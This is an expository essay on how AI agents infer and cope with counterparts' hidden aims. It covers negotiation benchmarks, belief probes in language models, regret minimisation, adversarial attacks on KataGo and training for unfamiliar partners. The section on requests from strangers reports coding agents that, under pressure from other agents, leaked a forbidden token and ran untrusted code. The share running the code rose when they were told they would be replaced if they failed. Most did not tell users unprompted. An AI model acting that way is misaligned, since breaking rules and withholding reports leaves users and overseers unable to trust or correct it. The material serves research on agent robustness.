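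There is less evidence on what happens when the models themselves differ in skill. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, compared 216 people, several frontier language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents gained the most, although others often rejected their aggressive proposals, while the language models traded more conservatively. Aggression worked there but had failed for "The Art of the Deal", perhaps because refusing one trade doesn't end a game the way a walkout ends a negotiation. But the study compares people and language models by totals within each group, so it can't show how much a language model would lose when playing against a more aggressive kind of agent.

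An experimenter has to pair different models to measure such losses. When a model plays a copy of itself, one copy's loss is the other's gain, so the model's average looks unremarkable. *PieArena*, a benchmark based on business-school negotiation exercises, includes both kinds of pairing as well as games against people. Its ranking method corrects for advantages built into the exercises, since a seller might earn more than a buyer just because the exercise favours sellers.

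Designers also build hidden motives into agents on purpose. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, a contest for negotiating programs, rewards an agent both for the agreement it reaches and for how well it deceives its opponent. Such an agent could easily deceive a buyer that infers a seller's priorities from its bids, as in Hindriks and Tykhonov's method. In *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, Smith reports that a researcher named Pei advises consumers, for now, to use AI shopping agents only to search for information.

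### Requests from a group of strangers

An agent trying to finish a job can also give something away because a stranger asks for it. In November 2026, TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* reported a test by the company AE Studio, in which coding agents had to repair faulty software and were explicitly told not to share an access token. In 181 trials, a group of 24 other agents pressured them to disclose the token and run untrusted code. The coding agents disclosed the token in 15% of the trials and ran the code in 24%. In an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%.

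Results varied widely between models. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, though its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 6%. Much of the leaked material came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, two cheaper models. The agents' own goals also affected their behavior. When the researchers warned them that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the untrusted code, compared with 19% without the warning.

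Only 8 of the 43 agents that disclosed the token told their users without being asked, though all 43 admitted it when asked. (These counts must include runs beyond the 181 trials, since 15% of 181 is only about 27.) A company that relied on its agent to report a leak would therefore usually not hear of one, but in this test, asking directly afterwards would have been an easy and effective check.

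The test took place at an internal hackathon, so it deserves less weight than a study with a published method. But in Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*, 20 researchers also found that autonomous agents were easy to manipulate into revealing private information.

Pressure can backfire, though. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* reports an experiment by the security company Check Point in which direct urging by scripted teammates lowered an agent's rate of rule-breaking from 33% to between 9% and 17%. Watching teammates change course raised it from 44% to as much as 98%. The agent seems to have resisted open persuasion much as the negotiators resisted open ruthlessness, and to have been less guarded when nobody was obviously trying to influence it.

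### What an agent needed to suspect

The rules of The Chameleon tell the models that one player is hostile. The models acted on this when they voted but failed to apply it when they chose their clues, so a total lack of suspicion can't explain the failure. The results also can't show how much the models held back because of the chameleon. An experimenter could find out by running the same game with no chameleon and telling the players so. If the clues were equally revealing in both versions, that would suggest the warning had no effect on what the models said.

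The negotiating agents had no such warning and had to judge their counterparts from the conversation. They often left when a counterpart was openly ruthless, but "Therapist 2.0", which was friendly but had instructions to extract as much as it could, did well. So their limited suspicion was a response to how a counterpart behaved. The test proposed earlier, in which two strangers have the same manner but opposite aims, would show whether the agents could also suspect a pleasant counterpart.

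AE Studio's agents had instructions not to share the token with any agent, friendly or hostile, so they didn't need to judge anyone's motives. A leak shows that an agent broke a rule, whatever it believed about the group. GPT-6.1-Sol's refusals may likewise show only that it follows rules well, not that it distrusts strangers. The purchasing agent could have a similar rule for its passwords, but a rule never to discuss its needs would prevent the deals that sharing them makes possible.

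A buying agent could adapt the set-narrowing strategy in The Chameleon by revealing information in steps. For example, it could give a range of delivery dates and wait for an offer before mentioning its budget. The comparison is limited because a chameleon that doesn't know the secret word is likely to slip, whereas a hostile seller knows exactly what a friendly one would say. Revealing less at first limits what the buyer can lose, but it may not expose a hostile seller.

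## Do agents work out what the counterpart wants, and act on it?

A buyer that reveals its budget to a hostile seller may have misjudged the seller, or may have judged it correctly and then failed to act on that judgement. Both mistakes look the same in a record of deals, but better information about sellers would fix only the first. Kingston and colleagues looked for the second mistake by checking whether models' actions fitted their stated beliefs. Other researchers have compared actions with predictions and with readings of a model's internal activity.

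### A correct prediction that changed nothing

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, on ten rounds of a game in which two players each choose football or ballet as an outing. The prompts used neutral letters in place of the outings' names. Both players get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose football, GPT-4 gets 10 and its partner gets 7, and if both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed. The partner was a program that alternated between the two, as people often do in this game, starting with football.

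GPT-4 picked its favourite option every time, so the players matched in only half the rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points. Matching in every round would have earned it 85. Yet when the researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, it predicted correctly from round 5 onwards. When it only observed the same game, it predicted correctly from round 3.

GPT-4 doesn't seem to have been refusing to budge as a strategy, although doing so can work because a partner that expects it does best to give in. When Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it started alternating from round 5, with the same partner and payoffs. This would have earned it 71 points if it picked its favourite until then. In a test with 195 people, those who played against the version that predicted first also scored higher in this game than those who played against ordinary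 GPT-4.

An agent can also understand its partner and still refuse to cooperate. The researchers told GPT-4 that its partner in a prisoner's dilemma would defect once and cooperate in every other round. GPT-4 defected throughout, which earned it the most points. It knew the payoffs in both games, so these tests concern uncertainty about the partner's policy.

### Reading a model's internal activity

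A prediction made on request may not exist until someone asks for it. To find out what information a model has at the moment it chooses, researchers can look at its internal activity, as Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu did in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into long lists of numbers. A *linear probe* multiplies the numbers in one list by weights, adds up the results, and converts the totals into probabilities:

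$$\hat{b} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + c)$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers, *W* and *c* are the probe's weights, and softmax converts the totals into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers fit the weights using games where they know the hidden fact, such as the opponent's card, and then test the probe on new games. A probe this simple can compute very little, so any information it extracts must already be in *h* in almost finished form.

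Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated games with two actions and random payoffs, a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 cards and up to three betting rounds, and The Chameleon with four players. The researchers prompted the models to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. They took the internal readings just before the model chose, and separately asked the model what it believed.

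| What the model had to infer | Kind of ignorance | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| How often the opponent plays each action | Unknown policy | Probe |
| The equilibrium of a game with stated payoffs | None, only a calculation | Probe |
| The opponent's card | Private information | Probe |
| The secret word in The Chameleon | Private information | Stated belief |
| Who the chameleon is | A hidden role, which determines what its holder wants | Probe |

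The secret word wasn't a fair test of probes because the possible words change from game to game, so the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe. Instead, they measured how similar the model's internal activity was to its own representation of each word.

The comparison also favours the probe because, for the first task, the researchers trained it on about 2,600 games, while the models got no practice. Each opponent's probability of playing A was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If an opponent has played A once and never B, its observed frequency of A is 100%, but the best estimate of its probability of playing A is two thirds. The probe can learn this correction through training, but a model that hasn't been told how the opponents were chosen has no way of knowing it. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from its training.

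Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the probe was just reconstructing the answer from the record of play. They trained an equally simple predictor on the payoffs and past moves, without using the model. This predictor was nearly as accurate as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played each action, so the probe's accuracy there may show only that the model had stored the past moves. But the predictor did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium, where the probe did well, so the model must have done some of that calculation itself.

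### Slower updating in later rounds

An agent could start with sound beliefs and then fail to update them properly. In one version of the repeated game, the agent learns from the prompt that the opponent is one of two types. In the paper's example, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second plays it 63% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds in favour of the first type by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44, and each B should multiply them by 0.72/0.37, or about 1.95, whether it is played in round 1 or round 15.

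Sobotka and colleagues compared the changes in a model's beliefs with the changes that Bayes' rule requires, both on a logarithmic scale. Early in the game, the two were much more strongly correlated for the internal readings than for the stated beliefs. Both correlations then declined, and the one for the internal readings fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the repeated games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's early internal updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small.

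Slow updating would probably do little harm in the example, because after ten rounds the odds typically favour the true type by about 12 to 1 and there isn't much left to learn. It is more dangerous if the counterpart can change. A seller's agent could behave well for many orders, then get new instructions and take advantage of a buyer that has almost stopped updating.

The researchers also trained a probe to recover individual past moves from Llama's internal activity in round 15. The probe learned to recover the opponent's first and latest moves quickly, and those in the middle most slowly. The researchers suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the beginning and end of a relationship and cheating in between. But they did not test such an opponent, and a move that is easier to recover doesn't necessarily influence the model's choice more.

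### When the types differ in their payoffs

The experiments that come closest to testing hidden objectives use two opponent types with different payoff tables. The model sees both tables in the prompt but has to work out from the opponent's moves which one applies. These are the model's payoffs in the printed example, a zero-sum game.

| | Type 1, opponent plays A | Type 1, opponent plays B | Type 2, opponent plays A | Type 2, opponent plays B |
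|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |

The model first has to work out how often each type would play A in equilibrium, which is about 51% of the time for the first type and 70% for the second. It then has to estimate how often its opponent has played A and decide which type fits better.

Sobotka and colleagues compared this with two easier versions. When the prompt stated how often each type plays A, the internal readings and stated beliefs of the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When the prompt gave separate frequencies for "blue" and "red" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. With payoff tables, it stayed at about that level or fell further, sometimes almost to the 50% expected by chance.

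Even a perfect observer would not score 100% on these tasks. In the payoff example, it would name the right type only about 78% of the time after 15 rounds, because players that choose A 51% of the time and players that choose it 70% of the time often produce similar records. In the example with frequencies of 28% and 63%, it would be right about 92% of the time. Some of the decline may therefore come from types that are harder to tell apart. This is unlikely to explain the drop in the version with coloured rounds, where a second pair of frequencies should, on average, make the types easier to distinguish. The researchers conclude that models can do each step separately but have trouble combining them, which seems right for at least that version.

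Llama and Qwen nevertheless chose the best response to the opponent's true type in 94% and 86% of the payoff-table games, more often than when the prompt stated the frequencies. These rates don't clearly show that a model can play well without identifying its opponent, because when an opponent plays its own mixed equilibrium, both of the model's actions earn the same on average. In the printed example, each action earns about 6.4 against the first type and about 6.1 against the second, so neither is the better reply. The high rates may come from other tables in which one action is better, or from how the researchers scored ties.

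Even this experiment covers only part of the purchasing agent's problem. Both possible types of counterpart are known in advance, and both are hostile because the game is zero-sum in either case. They differ only in how much they gain or lose from each outcome, so the model never has to distinguish a cooperative counterpart from a hostile one. A company that wanted to train a probe to make that distinction would need many conversations with sellers' agents whose instructions it already knew.

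### What acting on the belief would be worth

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether models use their beliefs in the repeated games where the model knows the payoffs but not the opponent's policy. They calculated that a model would have had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of games if it had played a best response to its internal reading of the opponent.

The 95% figure includes very small gains. The researchers calculated a model's payoff from the probability it gave each action, so a model that gave the better action a probability of 99% would still gain slightly by raising it to 100%. The size of the gain is more informative. On a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and responding perfectly to the opponent's true policy scores 100, Llama's play scored about 34, while a best response to its internal reading would have scored about 97. The conclusion was the same when the researchers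 counted only each model's most likely action.

Not all of this gap comes from failing to use beliefs about the opponent. In the paper's example game, action B gives the model a higher payoff whatever the opponent does (9.6 instead of 4.2, or 7.9 instead of 4.4). When payoffs are drawn at random, the model has such an action in half of all games. A model that chooses the other action in one of these games has failed to compare its own payoffs, because the better action is the same whatever it believes about the opponent.

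The models also preferred particular letters. When the best response to the internal reading was called A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but when it was called B, the probability was lower and varied widely. The preference for A held even when B came first in the list. In the remaining games, some of the gap could come from caution, or from the prompt's warning that players may adapt, though these opponents never adapted.

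The researchers then wrote the internal reading into the prompt. This strongly affected the models' choices and reduced the letter preference, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. Akata and colleagues had more success when they asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move first, perhaps because it then only had to match that move. In a game with random payoffs, a model with the right probabilities still has to weigh them against four different payoffs.

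### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use in its decision. Sobotka and colleagues therefore steered the models to test whether they used what the probe had found. They added the probe's weights to the model's internal activity, as if the model had inferred a different opponent, and checked whether its choices became more like those it makes when it really faces that opponent.

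In the repeated games, steering moved choices in the right direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the rate was about 50%. Steering also had no clear effect in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use the weaker word-matching method.

These results could mean that the model has a good estimate of its opponent but uses it poorly, or that its choices depend on a more complex representation and the probe's pattern is only one part of it. Sobotka and colleagues accept that they can't tell which is right, but argue that in both cases the model fails to use accurate information. They define an "internal belief" as whatever a linear probe can recover about the hidden fact, whether or not the model uses it. The argument holds under that definition, but it doesn't show that the model believes anything in the ordinary sense.

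Their payoff comparison is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how the model uses its internal activity. They also repeated it without a probe, using the models' stated beliefs, and found the same pattern. The models could therefore have earned more by acting on what they said about the opponent.

In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to read at around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. The type could still be read in the later layers, which suggests that the information had not disappeared by the time the model formed its choice. The timing fits the model identifying the type before choosing, but it doesn't prove that one causes the other.

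The main findings changed little when the researchers relabelled the actions Z and Y or described the game as a business decision by a chief executive. They also differed little between compressed and full-precision models. In versions of Qwen3 without instruction tuning, the internal readings were still mostly more accurate than the stated beliefs, so instruction tuning probably isn't the main cause of the gap. A more complex probe lost accuracy across the three versions of the type test much as the simple one did, which makes it less likely that the simple probe was just failing to detect information.

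### More recent models

OpenAI and Anthropic do not give outside researchers access to the internal activity of their commercial models, so Sobotka and colleagues could test only what these models said and did. They tested GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, and let GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason before answering.

The reasoning models stated much more accurate beliefs than the other models in nearly all the tests. They also did better with separate frequencies for blue and red rounds than with one frequency per type, while the other models did worse. When a model can write out its steps, the extra evidence seems to help more than the extra step hurts. The reasoning models' updates still drifted from Bayes' rule over time, but more slowly, and their preference for particular letters mostly disappeared.

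GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more than it did by best responding to its own stated belief in only 8.5% of trials with two actions, but in 28.1% of trials with three. The large gap seen in the open models had therefore nearly closed in the two-action games, but it was wider in the three-action games. It is not yet known whether a reasoning model would also lose payoff in the larger games, although more accurate beliefs and less letter bias should both help.

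### Judging attitudes to risk and reward

A counterpart's type includes how much risk it will accept and how long it is willing to wait for a reward. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can judge these attitudes in war games played on MiaoSuan, a Chinese platform. Its opponent-modelling part has 420 questions. In some, the model reads a description of part of a player's behaviour and judges whether that player seeks or avoids risk, or whether it prefers short-term or long-term rewards. In others, the model is given the player's attitude and chooses which of several actions the player would probably take next.

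The human volunteers came in three groups: people with basic knowledge of game theory, experienced players, and an elite group that included national-level competitors and instructors in military strategy. The table shows average scores for the two kinds of question, calculated from Yin and colleagues' category scores.

| | Inferring the attitude from behaviour | Predicting behaviour from the attitude |
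|---|---|---|
| Experienced players | 85 | 88 |
| Elite players | 86 | 85 |
| People with basic knowledge | 77 | 83 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 57 | 40 |
| Qwen3 | 53 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 51 | 42 |

All three models scored far below the least experienced people. They also did worse on the second kind of question than on the first, although the prompt had already told them the attitude. Two of the three human groups did better on the second kind, and the third did about equally well on both. So knowing a player's attitude isn't enough for these models to predict what that player would do. This failure occurs at an earlier step than the one in the repeated games, because an agent has to predict the counterpart's move before it can choose a reply.

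The human advantage is probably partly due to experience. The volunteers had studied or played strategy games, and the models may have known less about which moves count as risky on this platform. The correct answers presumably also rest on human judgement, which would favour human participants. The models date from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

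DeepSeek R1 recognised players who preferred long-term rewards 84% of the time, about as often as the experienced players did (83%), but it recognised players who preferred short-term rewards only 45% of the time. DeepSeek V3's scores were similarly uneven, at 80% and 42%. A model that tends to answer "long-term" whatever it reads would produce this pattern, so the high scores may be due more to that tendency than to insight. If the purchasing agent had the same tendency, it would often mistake a seller looking for a quick profit for one building a lasting relationship.

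## How does training change the behaviour?

Developers trained the language models in these tests mainly as general assistants, whereas agents that learn by playing games get their habits from the opponents and partners they practise with. A purchasing agent that practised against a seller that was always hostile would learn to Guard, and one that practised in a mostly friendly market would learn to Share. Neither would be ready for a kind of seller that never appeared in training.

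### Learning from regret

The easiest practice opponent to find is the agent itself, and in *self-play* an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. This can make strategies cycle. If the opponent in matching pennies favours heads, the matcher learns to show heads, the opponent switches to tails, and the matcher follows, so neither settles on choosing heads and tails at random with equal probability. In *fictitious play*, each player instead responds to the average of the other's past play. Eriksson and colleagues note that this provably settles in cooperative games but may not with more players or actions.

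*Counterfactual regret minimisation*, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, also relies on averages. Suppose again that Ann holds the queen in Kuhn poker, has checked, and must answer Bob's bet. Calling wins 2 if he has the jack and loses 2 if he has the king, while folding loses 1. The method works as follows:

1. Ann starts with any policy, such as calling half the time.
2. She works out what calling and folding would each earn against Bob's current policy. She weights the results by how likely the cards and Bob's moves are to produce this decision, ignoring how likely her own earlier moves were. (This is the "counterfactual" part.)
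3. An action's *regret* is what it would have earned minus what her current policy earns. She adds it to a running total.
4. In the next round she chooses each action in proportion to its total regret *R*, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, she gives all actions equal probability.
5. At the end she keeps the average of all the policies she has used, weighted by how often her own moves would have led to the decision.

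Step 4, as a formula, is

$$\sigma_{t+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R_t(a),\,0)}{\sum_b \max(R_t(b),\,0)}$$

Suppose Bob bets with both the king and the jack in the first round, then stops bluffing with the jack. Ann holds the queen, so Bob is equally likely to hold either card. Once he stops bluffing, she has to choose between calling and folding half as often, so calling is worth ½ × (−2) = −1 and folding is worth ½ × (−1) = −0.5.

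| Round | Bob bluffs with the jack | Ann calls | Value of calling | Value of folding | Total regret, calling | Total regret, folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | 50% | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | Never | 100% | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Never | 100% | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In round 4 the totals are equal, so Ann calls half the time again. Early policies change a lot from round to round, so the method keeps the average policy rather than the last one. If Bob bluffs with the jack one time in three, as he does in equilibrium, calling and folding are both worth −2/3 to Ann, so neither builds up regret and she has no reason to drop either.

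The guarantee follows from two inequalities. Let δ be the most that either player regrets per round, on average, not having used some other policy throughout. It shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Let σ̄ be Ann's average policy and ū her average payoff. Bob's low regret means that no single policy would have held her below ū − δ. Her own low regret means that ū is at least *v* − δ, because some policy guarantees her the value of the game, *v*. Together,

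$$\min_{\tau} u(\bar\sigma, \tau) \;\ge\; \bar u - \delta \;\ge\; v - 2\delta$$

so Ann's exploitability is at most 2δ, whoever she meets later.

The first inequality holds only because Bob's gain is Ann's loss. If the two were partners, Bob's low regret would show that he was doing well, but it wouldn't limit the harm a stranger could do to Ann. In the earlier game, Ann and Bob each pick one of two options and score only if their picks match. One pair may train until both always pick the first option, and another pair until both always pick the second. All four players have zero regret, but if they swap partners they score nothing. The guarantee also fails with three or more players, because the others' choices can combine against one player. Agents can still play well without the guarantee, as the program Pluribus did in 2019 when it used a version of the method to beat professionals at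 six-player poker.

A designer could apply the method to hidden objectives by treating the seller as if it wanted to minimise the buyer's payoff. The buyer would then learn to Guard, with the drawbacks this has in a friendly market.

### Superhuman and easy to beat

In large games, self-play can produce an agent that is very strong but also very easy to exploit. The best evidence comes from Go, in which two players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Both players see the whole board and each knows the other wants to win, so Go tests only how an agent handles an unfamiliar policy.

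KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play and chooses moves by searching possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and about 64 per move are enough for superhuman play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, but it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply in any position. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

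Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones around a smaller group. KataGo misjudges the ring's safety and does not defend it before the attacker can capture it. Human experts have copied this *cyclic attack* without a computer's help, and it also works against other strong Go programs.

The opponent's 97.3% win rate gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. KataGo averages 0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946 against this opponent, so its exploitability is at least 0.946. The maximum is 1, which is the exploitability of a program that always resigns.

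Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, starts a small share of the self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its evaluation from small patches of the board, and the developer suspected that this made large rings hard to assess. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

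The first defence worked perfectly against the original attacker, and the second limited most of its earlier attackers to winning a few per cent of games once the defender could search. All three defences failed against attackers that trained against the finished version. The table gives the attackers' win rates. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, a research organisation where several of the researchers worked.

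| Defended program | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | – | – | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | – | – | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% |

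In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack does not involve rings of stones, so completely fixing the cyclic weakness would still have left KataGo vulnerable.

More search helped the defender in some cases. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. However, the vision transformer lost 78% of its games even with 65,536 visits. A buyer that reasoned for longer before each decision might similarly gain some protection, but this may not always be enough.

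Attacking also took much less computing power than building the program. The gift attacker used 6% as much as its victim, and the separately trained attacker less than 5%. Those percentages are relative to all the computing power used to make the victim good at Go. Within the nine rounds of attack and defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that ways of finding attacks with less computing power could make the defence work. One candidate is MADRID, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents as a fast method that searches for situations where a policy fails, without training an opponent.

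The vision transformer lost too, so the convolutional network is probably not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play instead. A program that only plays against itself may rarely see a ring that matters, and so never learn to judge one. Counterfactual regret minimisation also uses self-play, but its basic form updates every decision in the game, including those that good players would avoid. Go is far too large for that. The self-play explanation remains a guess, because every program in these tests learned that way, leaving no other method for comparison. Tseng and colleagues propose training against whole populations of strategies, or using methods that approximate an equilibrium, such as the one behind DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego.

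KataGo has since gained transformer networks of its own, which misread fewer complicated fights, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. No one seems to have published an attack on them. They may be much stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built, but its defeat is a reason not to assume that they are safe from attack. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, based on an interview with the program's creator, still lists circular groups among Go programs' weaknesses.

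KataGo has also lost to more ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, after studying the program for months. Shin thought its weakness was being "too perfect", because it didn't take desperate risks even when it was behind. Self-play might explain this. A trap that an equal opponent would see through brings no reward in training, so the program doesn't learn to set traps for a person who might miss them. Three games are too few to establish this, and Shin wouldn't claim that he could beat KataGo consistently with a two-stone head start.

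Even if the purchasing agent has beaten every known trick, it may have learned to resist only those tricks. Its designer should test it by training a new attacker against the final version and measuring how much the attacker can take from it.

### Practising for unknown partners

Self-play causes a different problem when the agents want the same thing. Suppose two players must each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of the first nine levers scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. A self-play agent will learn to choose one of the nine, since its copy learns to choose the same one. Two agents from separate training runs usually settle on different levers, so they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points.

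Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer, Alex Peysakhovich and Jakob Foerster used this example in 2020 to introduce *other-play*. In their method the agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the training program randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable in the copy's version of the game. If *J* is the score of a pair and φ is a random relabelling, the agent looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[\,J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\,\right]$$

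Training shuffles the nine equal levers, so favouring one of them no longer works. Only the 0.9 lever stands out in every version, so both agents learn to choose it.

Other-play was tested in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Agents trained by ordinary self-play invent private codes, such as using a hint about a colour to mean "play your newest card". They score close to the maximum with copies of themselves and often score very badly with anyone else. Other-play agents scored much better with partners from separate training runs, and in a small trial they also did better with people. The method works only if the designer knows which parts of the game are interchangeable. It removes arbitrary codes but doesn't prepare the agent for a clumsy partner, or for one with a different but sensible convention.

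*Fictitious co-play*, which DJ Strouse and colleagues presented in 2021, trains agents to work with clumsy partners. The researchers trained a pool of agents by self-play from different random starting points. They saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training, so the pool contained beginners as well as experts. They then trained a new agent to do as well as possible with the whole pool. They tested it in a version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen. When paired with people it had never played with, the new agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play, and the people preferred it as a partner.

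In both games, every player knows that their partner wants a high score. The agent does not know its partner's policy, and in Hanabi players also have private information about the cards, but the agent never has to work out whether the stranger is on its side. The pool method could be extended to cover this uncertainty by including partners with different objectives. The mix of partners would then act as a prior, so a buyer trained among mostly friendly sellers would be badly prepared for a hostile market.

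Research on *ad hoc teamwork*, cooperating with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on anything beforehand, has since begun to vary the training environment as well as the partners. Kunal Jha and colleagues showed in 2025 that an agent could train with a single partner across a huge number of automatically generated kitchens and then cooperate with new partners in new kitchens. Conventions that suit one kitchen don't work in the next, so the agent has to learn more general habits, such as keeping out of its partner's way. MAESTRO, another method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, chooses the environment and the other player together for two-player training. This can matter because an opponent may be dangerous only in certain settings. For example, a deceptive seller's agent may be harmless except on large orders.

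### Training for caution

A designer can change what counts as success instead of changing the training partners. Eriksson and colleagues did this with the risk measure described earlier, the average payoff over the worst quarter of cases. If a fraction *q* of sellers are hostile, and *q* is at most a quarter, Share is worth 4(1 − 4*q*) to the purchasing agent under this measure. That beats Guard only when *q* is below one eighth, so a buyer trained this way would Share only if more than 87.5% of sellers were friendly. For a buyer trained on the ordinary average, the threshold would be 50%.

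Such a buyer gains 2 each time it guards against a hostile seller and loses 2 each time it guards against a friendly one. If 80% of sellers are friendly, it loses an average of 1.2 per deal. Its caution also depends on the market it was trained in. If 90% of the sellers in training were friendly, it would learn to Share and keep doing so in a market full of hostile ones.

The experiment covers 100 two-player games with random payoffs. When the players aimed for the highest joint payoff, ordinary training with the method that did best overall gave them an average payoff of 6.01, and the cautious version of the same method lowered this to −4.21. The reported average over the worst quarter rose from −9.40 to 23.73, but the size of the benefit is unknown because 23.73 is one of the impossible worst-quarter figures mentioned earlier. A reversed sign doesn't explain the error, because correcting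 it would fix the cautious result but change the ordinary one to 9.40, which is above the overall average of 6.01.

Even if the figures were correct, they would be weak evidence of how agents behave with strangers, because the two players in each game trained together. In the best-performing method, each player's updates also raised the sum of both players' payoffs. The results aren't reported separately for good and bad types. A better test would train the buyer with one set of sellers, then report its earnings from new friendly sellers and new hostile ones separately.

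### Language models that learn by playing

Developers can also train a language model by having it play games and making the replies that led to good results more likely. In 2025 Bo Liu and colleagues did this with SPIRAL, a self-play system for zero-sum games, including Kuhn poker. A small Qwen3 model trained on Kuhn poker alone improved on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. This transfer is useful, but it doesn't show that the model became harder to exploit. Experimenters would need to test that separately, because KataGo also trained by self-play and still lost to opponents trained to exploit it.

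Ordinary self-play also lacks the safeguard in step 5 of the regret method, because training usually produces the latest version of a model rather than an average of all its versions. In the poker example, Ann's latest policy after the first round was to call every time, which an opponent could easily have exploited.

A model with a memory can learn to adapt during a game if its training opponents vary. For example, in the earlier market where half the sellers were friendly, the purchasing agent did best by Sharing only after two cooperative gestures. Rewards alone could teach it to do that, without anyone programming it to use Bayes' rule. This is *in-context* inference, which means the agent works out what kind of seller it has met from the conversation, while its weights stay fixed after training.

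Marissa Weis and colleagues reported in 2026 that agents built on sequence models, which include language models, learned to work out how an opponent was playing and adjust within the same game. The agents had trained against a varied set of opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were known, so they were inferring an opponent's policy rather than a hidden aim. Adapting also exposed them to extortion, because an opponent could steer an agent that was trying to respond well. When such agents trained with one another, the pressure they put on each other led them to cooperate. A purchasing agent that adapts to its supplier might be steered in the same way without being able to push back.

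### Does instruction tuning make models predictable?

After learning to continue text, a *base model* usually goes through instruction tuning, which teaches it to answer requests. This step may cause the failures to randomise described earlier. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions. They asked each model 200 times for a random answer from each of five stated distributions, including a fair coin and a 70:30 choice, and measured how far the answers were from the stated odds.

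The average total variation distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. A program that always gave the most likely answer would score 0.54 on these five tasks, so the tuned Qwen model had hardly any randomness left. On the fair coin, Llama's distance rose from 0.05 to 0.41, so it went from choosing one side about 55% of the time to about 91%. If it played matching pennies that way, an opponent who knew its bias would win an average of 0.82 a round, up from 0.10.

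Two further comparisons make tuning a more likely cause than extra training in general. Researchers have released OLMo-2 at every stage of its training, and its distance grew each time:

| OLMo-2 after | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Learning from text only | 0.236 |
| Imitating example answers | 0.321 |
| Learning which answers people or other judges prefer | 0.411 |
| Rewards for answers that a program can check | 0.442 |

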